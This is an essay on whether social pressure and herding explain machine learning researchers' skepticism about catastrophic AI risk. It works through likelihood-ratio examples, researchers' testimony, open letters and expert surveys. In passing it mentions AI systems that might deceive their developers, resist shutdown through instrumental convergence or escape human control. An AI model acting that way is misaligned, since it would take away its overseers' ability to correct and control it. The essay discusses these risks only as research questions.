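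Fear makes voiced concern rarer but no less informative, as long as r is the same whether or not the risk is serious and nobody pretends to be concerned. A researcher voices concern with probability 0.6(1 − r) if the risk is serious and 0.2(1 − r) if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3 for any r below 1.

This matters when the researchers disagree. Suppose that eight out of ten dismiss the risk and two voice concern. If everyone is candid, an outsider who started at even odds should now put the probability of serious risk at about 3%. If half of the concerned researchers hide their view, she should put it at about 55%, because the dismissals still count against danger but are too weak to outweigh the two voiced concerns. A true diagnosis can therefore leave her more worried than she was at the start, but only if some researchers voice concern.

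The value of r could be higher when the danger is real, perhaps because companies with something to hide put more pressure on their staff. If concerned researchers hid their view 90% of the time when the risk was serious and never when it wasn't, a dismissal would have a ratio of about 1.18 and would be slight evidence of danger. But the same assumptions would make a voiced concern evidence of safety, with a ratio of 0.3, because researchers would speak freely mostly when the risk was not serious.

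The example also assumes that researchers who hide their concern dismiss the risk, whereas the 2022 diagnosis mostly described people keeping quiet. Suppose instead that concerned researchers keep quiet 90% of the time and unconcerned ones half the time, and that all of them speak honestly when they do speak. An open dismissal then keeps its full weight, with a ratio of 0.5, while silence is weak evidence of danger, with a ratio of about 1.28. If herding in machine learning consists of worried people saying nothing, it gives us a reason not to count LeCun's silent colleagues as agreeing with him, but no reason to discount what he says.

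### Ten dismissals or one repeated

The table assumes that the ten researchers made up their minds separately. If nine of them repeated what the tenth said, an outsider should count one dismissal. Starting from even odds, she would then put the probability of serious risk at 33% if the original researcher was candid. Ten independent dismissals would have lowered it to 0.1%.

Copying can therefore remove more of her reassurance than a good deal of dishonesty. If ten researchers reached their views independently, her estimate still falls to 7.5%, even when half of the concerned people in the field hide their concern. Her estimate is 33% if all ten are sincere but repeat one colleague.

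In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett proposes a test for when an extra opinion counts. If you are cheating in a logic exam and see that your equally able friends Beth and Chad have written the same answer, while Anna has written the opposite, you seem to have good reason to side with Beth and Chad, unless you saw Chad copy from Beth. By Barnett's test, Chad's agreement adds nothing to Beth's answer if you could have predicted his answer with certainty from hers before you looked at it.

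By this test, people's judgments can depend on one another even if the people have never met. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. One woman judges by head movements instead, a method that is equally reliable. If she says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, you should consider the two equally likely, because the millions were bound to agree with one another.

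If Yudkowsky is right that experts who place AGI decades away are mostly judging by this year's tools, a thousand of them may provide little more evidence than one, even if none of them copied anyone. The same would be true of a thousand concerned researchers who all relied on comparing AI's effect on people with people's effect on other species.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that people who rely on others usually exercise some judgment. Chad might look over Beth's answer before copying it. Barnett agrees that Chad's opinion would then be some evidence, provided he sometimes corrects her. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad catches half of her mistakes and never spoils a correct answer. If he agrees with her, the probability that she is right rises from 83% to 91%. If he had worked out the answer separately and were as reliable as Beth, it would rise to 96%. *When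 experts disagree* (2006) also disputes the philosopher Alvin Goldman's principle that non-independent opinions add nothing.

Most machine learning researchers who deferred to their colleagues were probably more like the Chad who did a quick check than the Chad who copied blindly. They would have noticed some bad arguments for safety, but few would have noticed a mistake in an argument they never heard anyone spell out.

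### What it takes to call someone biased

So far the example has assumed that the diagnosis is true. In practice, someone has to decide that the skeptics are biased, and that person usually disagrees with them. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines four ways to reach that conclusion and finds that people are justified in drawing it less often than they think.

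A researcher worried about AI risk might reason that he is right, so LeCun is wrong, and that LeCun must be biased because he is too well informed and clever to be wrong for any other reason. Ballantyne calls this dogmatic dismissal and rejects it, as Christensen does in the restaurant bill case.

Sometimes the evidence is so strong that only a biased person could resist it, as with members of the Flat Earth Society, who have seen photographs of the Earth from space. Ballantyne accepts inferring bias from disagreement in such cases, but thinks that few important disputes are like this. Nobody has evidence about an AI catastrophe that is as conclusive as those photographs.

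People also look into their own minds, find no bias, and conclude that the other side must be biased. Ballantyne distrusts this inference because of research on the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others much more than in oneself. People judge others by their behavior but themselves by introspection, which usually doesn't reveal biases. They also tend to think well of themselves. In a 1977 survey, 94% of college teachers rated their own work as above average.

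Disagreeing with someone can lead people to accuse them of bias. Among American and Canadian students, those who opposed the US president's decision to invade Iraq thought he had been more biased by self-interest than those who supported it did.

A careful herding diagnosis takes a better approach. It identifies something that tends to distort people's judgment and shows that it applies to the person in question. If the man next to you at a school music contest insists that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and you learn that he is Aksel's father, you can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the performances, as Christensen's independence principle requires.

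Ballantyne adds that the accuser should look for "enlightening" factors that might counteract the bias. Aksel's father, for example, might be a professional judge with special training in avoiding favoritism. A machine learning researcher may have colleagues who laugh at talk of extinction, but he may also have a secure job, a habit of contradicting them, and years of experience with how AI systems fail. Someone looking only for signs of conformity will probably miss these factors.

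Finally, the accuser has to check whether the same factor applies to him. If it does, Ballantyne says, the strategy will "explode in our hands" and debunk both sides. Studying psychology may not make him fairer, because *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* warns that knowing about biases gives people more ways to dismiss any argument they don't like.

### The same discount for concerned researchers

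Kahane likewise says that anyone who debunks an opponent's belief to support their own should at least rule out first that a similar influence produced their own belief. The philosopher Peter Singer suggests that people may think as they do about abortion and euthanasia because Christianity dominated their society for two thousand years. Kahane replies that Nietzsche would have called Singer's own utilitarianism a leftover of Christian morality.

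The worked example can be changed so that researchers feign concern instead of hiding it. Suppose that in a community of concerned researchers, everyone who is privately concerned says so, and an unconcerned member feigns concern half the time, to fit in or to keep a grant. A member will then voice concern with probability 0.8 if the risk is serious and 0.6 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio of a voiced concern falls from 3 to 1.33.

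An outsider who discounts only one side can reach almost any conclusion she likes. Suppose ten machine learning researchers dismiss the risk and ten safety researchers voice concern, all independently, and she starts at even odds:

- If she assumes that nine in ten concerned machine learning researchers hide their view but takes the safety researchers at their word, she should put the probability of serious risk above 99.99%.
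- If she takes the machine learning researchers at their word but assumes that nine in ten unconcerned safety researchers feign concern, she should put it at about 0.15%.
- If she makes both assumptions, she should put it at about 50%, where she started.

All twenty people have said the same things in each case.

One can apply the same standard to both sides and still think the pressures on them differ. Even proponents of the 2022 diagnosis didn't think machine learning researchers were risking their jobs, whereas someone who works at an organization that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe may have more to lose if she decides there won't be one. She might also lose the respect of friends who have built their lives around preventing it.

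On the other hand, hiding a view is easier than feigning one. A worried researcher in an unworried department can avoid the subject. A safety researcher who has stopped worrying can keep quiet too, but if her job includes writing papers about the danger, she may have to defend claims she no longer believes. Many people would find that hard to keep up for years, and might instead leave or talk themselves back into believing. Those who convinced themselves again would be sincere, but their concern would be weaker evidence about AI.

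Nor does pressure among concerned researchers always favor alarm. The suspicion about Cotra and Carlsmith was that it had made their forecasts too moderate.

People also choose which community to join, and this can distort its collective opinion even if every member is candid. Kahane mentions an example from philosophy. Most philosophers think that Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give people a life of pleasant illusions, refutes the view that only pleasure matters. But the philosopher Tim Mulgan points out that many undergraduates are unconvinced, and that few of the unconvinced ones become philosophers.

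AI safety has the same problem, as Yampolskiy's critics pointed out. In an online discussion of the 2022 diagnosis, one participant suggested that self-selection mostly explained why the arguments for danger were so widely accepted among effective altruists, who look for the most useful ways to do good. Suppose that 95% of the people who join a safety organization would be concerned if the risk were serious, and 85% if it weren't. One member's sincere concern would then be evidence of serious risk with a likelihood ratio of only 1.12. Machine learning may instead select for skeptics, because people who think advanced AI would kill everyone have a reason not to help build it.

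### Back to the arguments

The more an outsider discounts both groups, the more she has to rely on the arguments about AI itself. If a researcher worried about AI risk convinces her that skeptics are herding, she also has reason, if she is consistent, to examine his community. He may then have to explain why he thinks AI is dangerous, which is what critics of the diagnosis wanted him to do.

In the example, she can still give full weight to statements by people who speak against the pressure around them. A machine learning researcher's warning of extinction, such as Krueger's, would have a ratio of 3. In the community where half of the unconcerned members feign concern, a member's open statement that the danger is overblown would have a ratio of 0.5, the same as if nobody feigned concern.

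Even then, she should ask whether the dissenter just enjoys disagreeing. In another of Barnett's exam cases, Chad rolls a die. If he gets a six, he writes the opposite of Beth's answer, and otherwise he copies it. Once you know Beth's answer, Chad's gives you no further evidence about the exam question, because the only other thing it depends on is the die.

An outsider may also be unable to rely on the arguments alone, because she often has to take their premises from researchers. For example, she can't easily find out whether developers will be able to detect deception by examining a system's internals. She would do better to ask researchers about narrow technical points than to discount everyone's word on such questions. Researchers have more direct evidence on those points than on whether AI will kill everyone, and they may feel less pressure about them.

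Kahane notes that people eventually run out of reasons for a belief, and that the belief's origin matters most at that point. He is writing about ethics, where people who have given all their arguments still have to rely on intuition. Similarly, two people may have read the same essays about AI, yet one still finds a takeover far-fetched while the other finds it quite likely. If each absorbed that feeling from colleagues, neither has a further argument to support it, and both should be less sure of their estimates.

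## Reports of self-censorship as evidence

Critics who call the herding diagnosis Bulverism accuse its proponents of guessing at other people's motives. Proponents can reply that some people in the field have described their own motives. If a researcher says he was worried about AI but kept quiet because he feared what his colleagues would think, his account shows, without any guessing, that researchers sometimes stay silent to protect their reputations.

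Researchers' testimony is good evidence that they kept quiet to protect their reputations, but poor evidence of whether they took part in a cascade. A researcher who decides not to raise a subject at lunch usually knows it but, as the smoke experiment suggests, is much less likely to notice his opinions drifting toward those of his colleagues.

### Researchers on themselves and their colleagues

One of the most detailed accounts of the taboo comes from a commenter in the 2022 forum discussion who had worked early in their career at an AI lab in one of the largest technology companies. The commenter tried to talk to colleagues about large-scale risks and found that mentioning AGI safety was a faux pas, even over lunch. It distracted the group from the problems it had to solve, was rude because it implied that work everyone cared about might be harmful, and lowered the speaker's status by associating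 them with an online subculture whose politics colleagues distrusted.

This is a first-hand account, though it is anonymous and recalls an earlier job. The commenter raised the subject openly and colleagues made that unpleasant, so this isn't a case of someone hiding a view. The three explanations are also largely the commenter's inferences about what those colleagues were thinking, and testimony was supposed to replace that kind of inference. The first explanation is fairly innocent too, since the group wasn't working on anything much like AGI and its members may have just wanted to talk about their own research.

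Yoshua Bengio is a more prominent witness. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and in 2023 he began warning that AI could escape human control. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he describes his earlier views. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its argument that an AI with the wrong goals could be dangerous, but he still believed that AI research was on a good course. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and he expected large benefits long before then. He also thought human-level AI would probably work so differently from existing systems that it was hard to design safety mechanisms for it.

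When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was impressed, and after GPT-4 he shortened his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

Bengio believed the reassuring arguments, which he says were still common in the field, and he does not say that he hid anything. He changed his mind as the systems improved, as one would expect of someone whose disagreement was informed. He does admit to "looking the other way", and he writes that it is painful to think your life's work might be destructive. But that pain comes from attachment to one's own work, and a researcher with no colleagues could feel it. Proponents of the 2022 diagnosis had also specifically denied that self-deception was the core problem. Krueger's admission that he assumed other researchers had good reasons for their calm is much better evidence of deference.

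Bengio was partly trying to correct a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work. He had told the BBC only that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers on doing something useful. A reporter can misdescribe someone's feelings even after interviewing them, so second-hand accounts of what researchers privately feel call for some caution.

That applies to Bengio's own account of his colleagues. In a 2024 University Affairs interview, *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’*, he said that many people had worried about the risks "but didn't speak up for fear of being judged." This is close to the original diagnosis, and Bengio was in a good position to know, as the founder of Mila, a large AI institute in Montreal. But he was speaking about unnamed people after opinion had shifted, and he didn't say how many there were or how he had learned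 of their worries.

Bengio's memories of his own past are not entirely consistent either. He told *University Affairs* that for a long time "only a few nuts like me" had urged caution, but less than a year earlier he had written that for most of his career he didn't think about whether his research could be misused. He may have had different periods in mind. Still, people have trouble remembering accurately how worried they were before worry became respectable, and even more trouble remembering how worried others were.

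Some of Bengio's colleagues told him openly why they objected. He said in a 2023 interview that the most frequent reaction at Mila came from people who were mostly concerned about discrimination and human rights, and who made the Distraction Argument to him.

### Employees who feared their employers

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They warned that losing control of AI could lead to human extinction. They wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. Some of them also feared retaliation.

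The signers asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and not to punish critics by interfering with financial benefits they had already earned. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent organization. According to TechRepublic, the letter came about two weeks after the public learned of restrictive nondisclosure agreements for employees leaving OpenAI.

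The signatories were describing their own current situation, and they reported holding something back. All four serving OpenAI employees signed anonymously, while five of the seven former OpenAI employees gave their names. One serving DeepMind employee signed by name. The numbers are tiny, but the pattern is consistent with what the signatories wrote and is what one would expect if people at OpenAI feared for their jobs.

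The original 2022 diagnosis was about researchers who didn't tell one another their worries for fear of ridicule. The letter's signers described a different fear and did not mention ridicule. Daniel Ziegler, who helped organize the letter, later said that he hadn't been afraid to speak out internally when he worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021. If that was typical, his colleagues could hear and weigh the worries of concerned staff, and it was outsiders who couldn't.

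The two fears differ in what would remove them. A professor who keeps quiet because her colleagues would laugh can speak once they stop laughing, while an employee with a confidentiality agreement has to keep quiet even if every colleague agrees with her. The employee's silence may deprive the public of important information, but it doesn't explain why machine learning researchers are skeptical.

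The letter is also a problem for proponents of the 2022 diagnosis, who thought researchers could say much more about AGI without risking their jobs. That may have been true of professors and of company researchers speaking in general terms, but employees who wanted to publicly criticize their own company's safety measures evidently thought it was risky.

Saunders (2024), another signer, told a Senate committee that he had resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith that AI companies would make responsible decisions about AGI by themselves. He was speaking out, and he left because he distrusted the companies, not because of a taboo among his colleagues.

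### The pacing letter

By July 2026, employees of AI companies were signing letters about risk in far larger numbers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports on "Pacing the Frontier", a statement whose signers asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

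A signature shows that someone is willing to speak now, but not that she was hiding her opinion before or that colleagues who didn't sign are hiding theirs. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces a count in which the signers made up 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn. The people who didn't sign may have disagreed, or they may not have been asked, since the organizers seem to have concentrated on senior staff.

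An Anthropic employee who signed the letter was also agreeing with her chief executive, so any social pressure at Anthropic over it was probably pressure to sign.

Letters can still reduce pluralistic ignorance, because employees learn from them how many of their colleagues agree with them. Staff at Google and OpenAI explained this in a different letter in 2026, about military uses of AI. They accused the government of setting the companies against each other, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). They wanted the letter to create that shared knowledge, but it doesn't follow that most people at those companies privately agreed with them.

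### What Jacob Coxon heard in private

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 gave proponents of the diagnosis their most recent evidence. In the post announcing his resignation, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". He said he heard the same people express fear in private.

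Coxon gave his name, and he was describing conversations from his current job, so memory is less of a problem than it was for Bengio. But he was reporting the fears of people he didn't name, and he didn't say that he had hidden his own.

The motive Coxon reports fits the original diagnosis, since people who soften their words to sound sensible are worried about looking foolish, regardless of their contracts. But these people were not skeptics. According to Axios, Amodei told reporters in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Fortune (2026) notes that more senior people had said much the same as Coxon at least four times since 2023. If Coxon is right, leaders who already warn in public are more frightened than they sound, but this has no bearing on whether LeCun means what he says.

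Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, joined Hubinger in backing Coxon publicly while keeping his job. Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. This could be because they know more, or because junior employees are equally worried but less willing to say so. Axios reporters gave some support to Coxon's account, writing that they had talked for months with dozens of people inside these companies who sounded increasingly scared. These sources are anonymous, and scared people may be more willing than others to talk to reporters.

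Critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations. Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic by leaving two months before they would have vested, though Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he still has equity in OpenAI. He also made concessions that someone bent on alarming people would probably have left out. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he never called the companies' safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate given the pressure to race. All this makes him a more believable witness to what people around him fear, but those people could be mistaken about AI.

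Of the six accounts in the table, only Bengio's remark to *University Affairs* and the 2024 letter describe people keeping quiet about their concerns. Only Bengio's remark attributes the silence to fear of being judged.

| Account | Who was quiet | Speaker | When | Did anyone hide a view? | Feared consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum commenter, 2022 | Nobody, since the commenter spoke up | Anonymous | In retrospect | No | Colleagues' disapproval |
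| Bengio's essay, 2023 | Nobody, since he believed what he said | Named | In retrospect | No | None |
| Bengio in University Affairs, 2024 | Unnamed others | Named | In retrospect | Yes | Other people's judgment |
| *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2024 | The signers | Seven named, six anonymous | At the time | Yes | Retaliation and breach of contract |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Nobody | Prominent signers named | At the time | No | None |
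| Coxon, 2026 | Unnamed executives and senior researchers | Named | At the time | Partly, by softening it | Not sounding sensible |

### From silent worriers to vocal skeptics

Even if all of these people are right, a proponent of the diagnosis still has to show that the silence of some worried researchers is evidence about why many others said that AI was not dangerous.

People can only report hiding a concern if they had one. One field of a thousand researchers might have 40 who are worried about AI, all of whom hide it. Another field of the same size might have 400 who are worried, 40 of whom hide it. If the 40 in each field came forward years later, their stories would be similar, even though every worried researcher in the first field was afraid to speak and nine out of ten in the second spoke freely. Readers also couldn't tell from these stories whether the sincerely unworried researchers,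 960 in the first field and 600 in the second, had weighed the arguments, copied one another or never thought about it.

If a vocal skeptic admitted to publishing dismissals of AI risk while privately fearing it, that would be much stronger evidence. Several such admissions would make it reasonable to wonder about other skeptics, but these accounts include none. Bengio comes closest to being a former skeptic, and he says he sincerely believed the arguments he later gave up. His case therefore counts slightly against the idea that vocal skeptics are hiding their fears.

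The number of confessions is a poor guide to how many researchers hid their worries, and it could be too low or too high. Researchers who are still afraid won't come forward, so there may be many more of them. But since 2023, people have been able to say with little risk that they had been worried all along, which makes them look farsighted. Someone who just never raised the subject may also remember having been afraid to. Bengio's admission that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" is more credible partly because it is less flattering.

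A person's fear of ridicule also doesn't show that anyone would have ridiculed him. The lab commenter had actually met disapproval, but someone who never spoke up can only guess how his colleagues would have reacted, and such guesses are often wrong in cases of pluralistic ignorance.

### How to ask researchers directly

We would need a survey to know whether hiding was common, and there doesn't seem to be one from 2025 or 2026 that asks AI researchers whether they censor themselves about catastrophic risk. Surveys have covered related topics. For example, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) questioned 111 AI experts about their beliefs, their familiarity with safety research and the effect of different arguments on their views.

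Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only 3% of AI researchers said they were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, compared with 11% who named malicious use. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the survey team's complaint that the range of researchers' views is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". This is a different problem from self-censorship, because a researcher may speak openly to all her colleagues and still never appear in a newspaper.

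A survey of American scientists is a better model, though it was not about AI risk. Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* reports that the survey asked whether respondents had taken particular steps since January 2025 because they feared consequences for their work or career. More than half had reviewed or changed key words in research proposals, almost half had reframed research topics, and 43% had warned students or collaborators to be careful about what they said publicly. More than a third had dropped plans to study one or more topics.

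These questions work well because they ask about acts during a definite period. Most people can remember whether they cut a phrase from a grant application, but "Do you feel free to speak?" invites them to report a mood. Pollsters could ask AI researchers whether, in the past year, they had:

- removed a statement about catastrophic risk from a paper or a grant application;
- avoided the subject with a colleague who might have disagreed;
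- advised a student not to work on it or mention it.

Survey designers should ask each question about two kinds of opinion: that the danger is greater than colleagues think, and that it is smaller. If researchers hid both kinds equally often, the taboo would be on the subject itself, or on disagreeing with colleagues, rather than on expressing worry. Respondents should also give their reason for staying silent, choosing among fear of ridicule, fear of their employer, a contractual restriction, and having nothing worth saying. Without the last option, the survey would count researchers who had nothing worth saying as afraid to speak.

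Researchers who hide a view from their colleagues may not trust a pollster's promise of anonymity. Pollsters can get around this by having each respondent toss a coin privately, answer "yes" if it comes up heads, and tell the truth if it comes up tails. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the pollster can still estimate the total. If 600 out of 1,000 respondents answer "yes", about 500 did so because of the coin. The other 100 come from the 500 or so who answered truthfully, so about 20% of researchers have hidden their view. The coin makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, it could easily be off by six percentage points either way.

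Pollsters running an anonymous survey should draw names at random from the author lists of major conferences and follow up with people who don't reply. If they just posted a link, people with a story about being silenced would be the most likely to respond. The results would also describe only the year of the survey, so a survey run now couldn't establish what researchers were afraid to say in 2015.

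### Skeptics who apologize and worriers who hold back

People who doubt the danger also report pressure to be careful about what they say. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) compares attending conferences on the threat of AGI to attending a service for somebody else's faith. Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who writes about AI policy, reports that in the policy and legal conversations he has joined, people who raise doubts about AGI first apologize for seeming skeptical and insist they are not skeptics. He thinks this apology gives them credibility by showing loyalty to the group.

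Salvaggio gives his name and describes meetings he attended, but he doesn't name the people who apologized, and he is interpreting their motives. Like the executives in Coxon's post, they express a milder view than they might have chosen, though they tone down doubt rather than fear. Salvaggio himself speaks openly, calling a skeptic "the worst thing you can be in the AI world". His account concerns policy circles, so it doesn't contradict what the commenter found at lunch in a company lab. People in each place may be cautious about offending the majority there.

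Claims that skeptics have lost work because of their views are harder to assess. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, a technology critic's reply to the journalist Casey Newton, claims that some skeptics suffer "severe career consequences" for resisting hype, but gives no example. The skepticism it discusses is also mostly about the industry's promises. Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist whom the article defends against Newton, expects superintelligence to arrive eventually. A skeptic who had never discussed extinction could lose a job for saying that AI products don't work.

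Skeptics of the focus on catastrophe still get large audiences. According to Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a keynote speech called "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?", in which she criticized researchers for focusing on the wrong risks. A well-known sociologist risks less by saying this than a junior employee of a safety organization does, so her speech is weak evidence about what junior people feel able to say.

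Complaints also come from inside the safety community. In the 2022 discussion, one participant said that people working on AI safety were afraid to voice unusual thoughts too. He had found it hard to get a hearing for arguments outside the range the community accepted, which he blamed on listeners who didn't take the time to follow each step, but he wasn't afraid to make them. In a separate forum argument, a participant objected that an advocate of halting AI development accused people who disagreed with him of lying for personal gain. Accusations like that make it harder to hold a moderate view, though this participant answered them openly and at length.

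The clearest first-hand case of self-censorship in the 2022 discussion comes from the commenter who had described the taboo at the company lab. The commenter had an idea for getting machine learning researchers to take AI safety seriously, but believed it was unpopular both with those researchers and on the forum. They declined to share it, explaining, "I don't have enough social capital here." They feared for their reputation with an audience that included researchers concerned about AI risk.

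The commenter later decided that they had been right to keep quiet. They had come to think that expressing the idea badly could do more harm than they had first supposed, and they were grateful for the social pressure that had stopped them.

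## Missing engagement with the arguments as evidence

Reports of self-censorship are weak evidence about researchers who were sincerely unworried. Concerned researchers can answer the charge of evasion differently in their case. If some skeptics never considered the arguments for danger, explaining their skepticism by herding doesn't evade any reasons they had, and it's fair to ask why they never looked.

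This reply is hasty, because someone can have a reason to doubt the danger without having read about it. A roboticist who sees how slowly robot hands improve may conclude that machines won't run the economy this century. Even if she has never engaged with the arguments for an AI catastrophe, a concerned researcher should still answer her point about the hands. The reply therefore works only against skeptics who have neither answered the case for danger nor offered a case of their own, and Narayanan and Kapoor, among others, have published theirs.

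### Showing that a response is missing

To show that skeptics haven't engaged, you need a named argument, a defined group of people, and a search that would have found a response if there had been one.

"The case for AI risk" is too vague to search for, since a person can answer one version of it and never encounter another. Grace (2022) gives a more definite version in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), where she writes the case out as numbered premises before listing the gaps she sees in it. The first premise is that any given superhuman AI system would probably be goal-directed. She gives three reasons: goal-directed behavior is economically valuable, training may produce it unintentionally, and a system with some goal-directedness may tend to acquire more. LeCun's argument that machines won't seek control would count as a response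 to that premise, even if he has never seen her list.

The choice of group matters because people can narrow "the field" to exclude any counterexample as atypical. Everyone with a paper at a particular conference in a particular year is a fixed group, so you can check a claim about them by sampling the authors.

How much you can learn from a search that finds nothing depends on where you looked. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a researcher has responded to Grace's premise somewhere. If you search only journals, which would catch 30% of responses, and find nothing, that probability falls only to 41%. If you also search his talks, interviews and posts, which together with journals would catch 95% of responses, and still find nothing, it falls to about 5%.

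You can test a search by checking whether it finds responses you already know about. A search for published criticism should find Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), which reviews the tacit assumptions behind existential AI risks in the journal *AI and Ethics*. A search that misses both can't support the claim that nobody has responded.

Most researchers never publish anything about questions outside their own work, so finding out what they have considered requires asking them. Even a complete search of published work would reveal little about it.

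### What researchers had heard of

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people. Most had published papers at NeurIPS, and the rest were about 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship. About 10% responded. Of the 111 people in the sample, roughly two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

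Respondents rated how well they knew several concepts, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in existence, whatever their main goals are. Much of the argument that an AI would resist being shut down depends on it. Field combined the two lowest answers, "never heard of it" and "heard of it":

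| Concept | Meaning | Never or only heard of it, everyone | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI to reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Keeping control of AI that becomes more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different goals pursuing the same subgoals | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
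| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |

Field overstates the experts' ignorance in his abstract. He writes that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% must have known a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

Respondents who knew the safety concepts were somewhat less likely to hold skeptical views. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. The gap was wider for scalable oversight, where 15% of those who knew the term thought people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well. But familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with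 the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which means the two share about 5% of their variance.

In an older study, Vael Gates spent more time with each person, interviewing 97 AI researchers about the future of the technology in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from submissions to NeurIPS and another large conference, ICML, and found the other five through recommendations. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

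Gates then gave them an argument about an AI chief executive told to maximize profit without exploiting anyone or causing side effects. According to the argument, nobody knows how to put such wishes into a form a computer can optimize, so a highly intelligent system may fail to do exactly what its designers intended, with dangerous results. At some point in the conversation, 55 researchers called this argument valid and 58 called it invalid. Since only 95 gave any answer, at least 18 said both.

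People raised objections on the spot, whether or not they had heard of alignment before. Common ones were that developers would solve such problems in the ordinary course of their work, that they would test systems before releasing them, and that people's goals don't match perfectly either. Narayanan and Kapoor later published a much fuller version of the point about testing. So a researcher who has never engaged with the argument may come up with a decent reply the first time they discuss it.

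The counts are rough because one person tagged most of the answers, knowing who had given them, and because Gates skipped some questions with researchers who seemed uninterested.

### Terms and arguments

Someone can know an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 43% of respondents had never heard of empirical risk minimization or had only heard of it, but anyone who trains a neural network in the usual way is doing it. The same is true of instrumental convergence, since 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to what the term means. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% accepted the idea while barely knowing the term. Among the researchers Gates interviewed, about half of those who had never heard of alignment found the argument valid once they heard it, and those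 who had heard of alignment were only a little more likely to find it valid.

Unfamiliarity doesn't make people skeptics, either. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Even if everyone who knew about instrumental convergence agreed, most of those who didn't know about it must have agreed too.

Conversely, a researcher may know the term from a joke at a conference without ever having considered whether the argument works. To find out whether people have considered an argument, an investigator would have to ask them to state it and say which step they reject. One of Field's respondents came close to doing this unprompted. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, this person wrote that intelligence and autonomy are separate and that language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives".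 That is a reply to the first premise on Grace's list, regardless of how the respondent answered the question about instrumental convergence.

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with its premises. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further and cites him as showing that experts' disagreement "follows partly from" their differing exposure to safety considerations. His survey can't show that, because worry could lead people to read about AI safety. The safety researchers in the survey could also account for much of the correlation between familiarity and worry. There were only about ten of them, but they could be nearly half of the roughly two dozen respondents who knew instrumental convergence, and they disagreed far more strongly than the academics with the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated.

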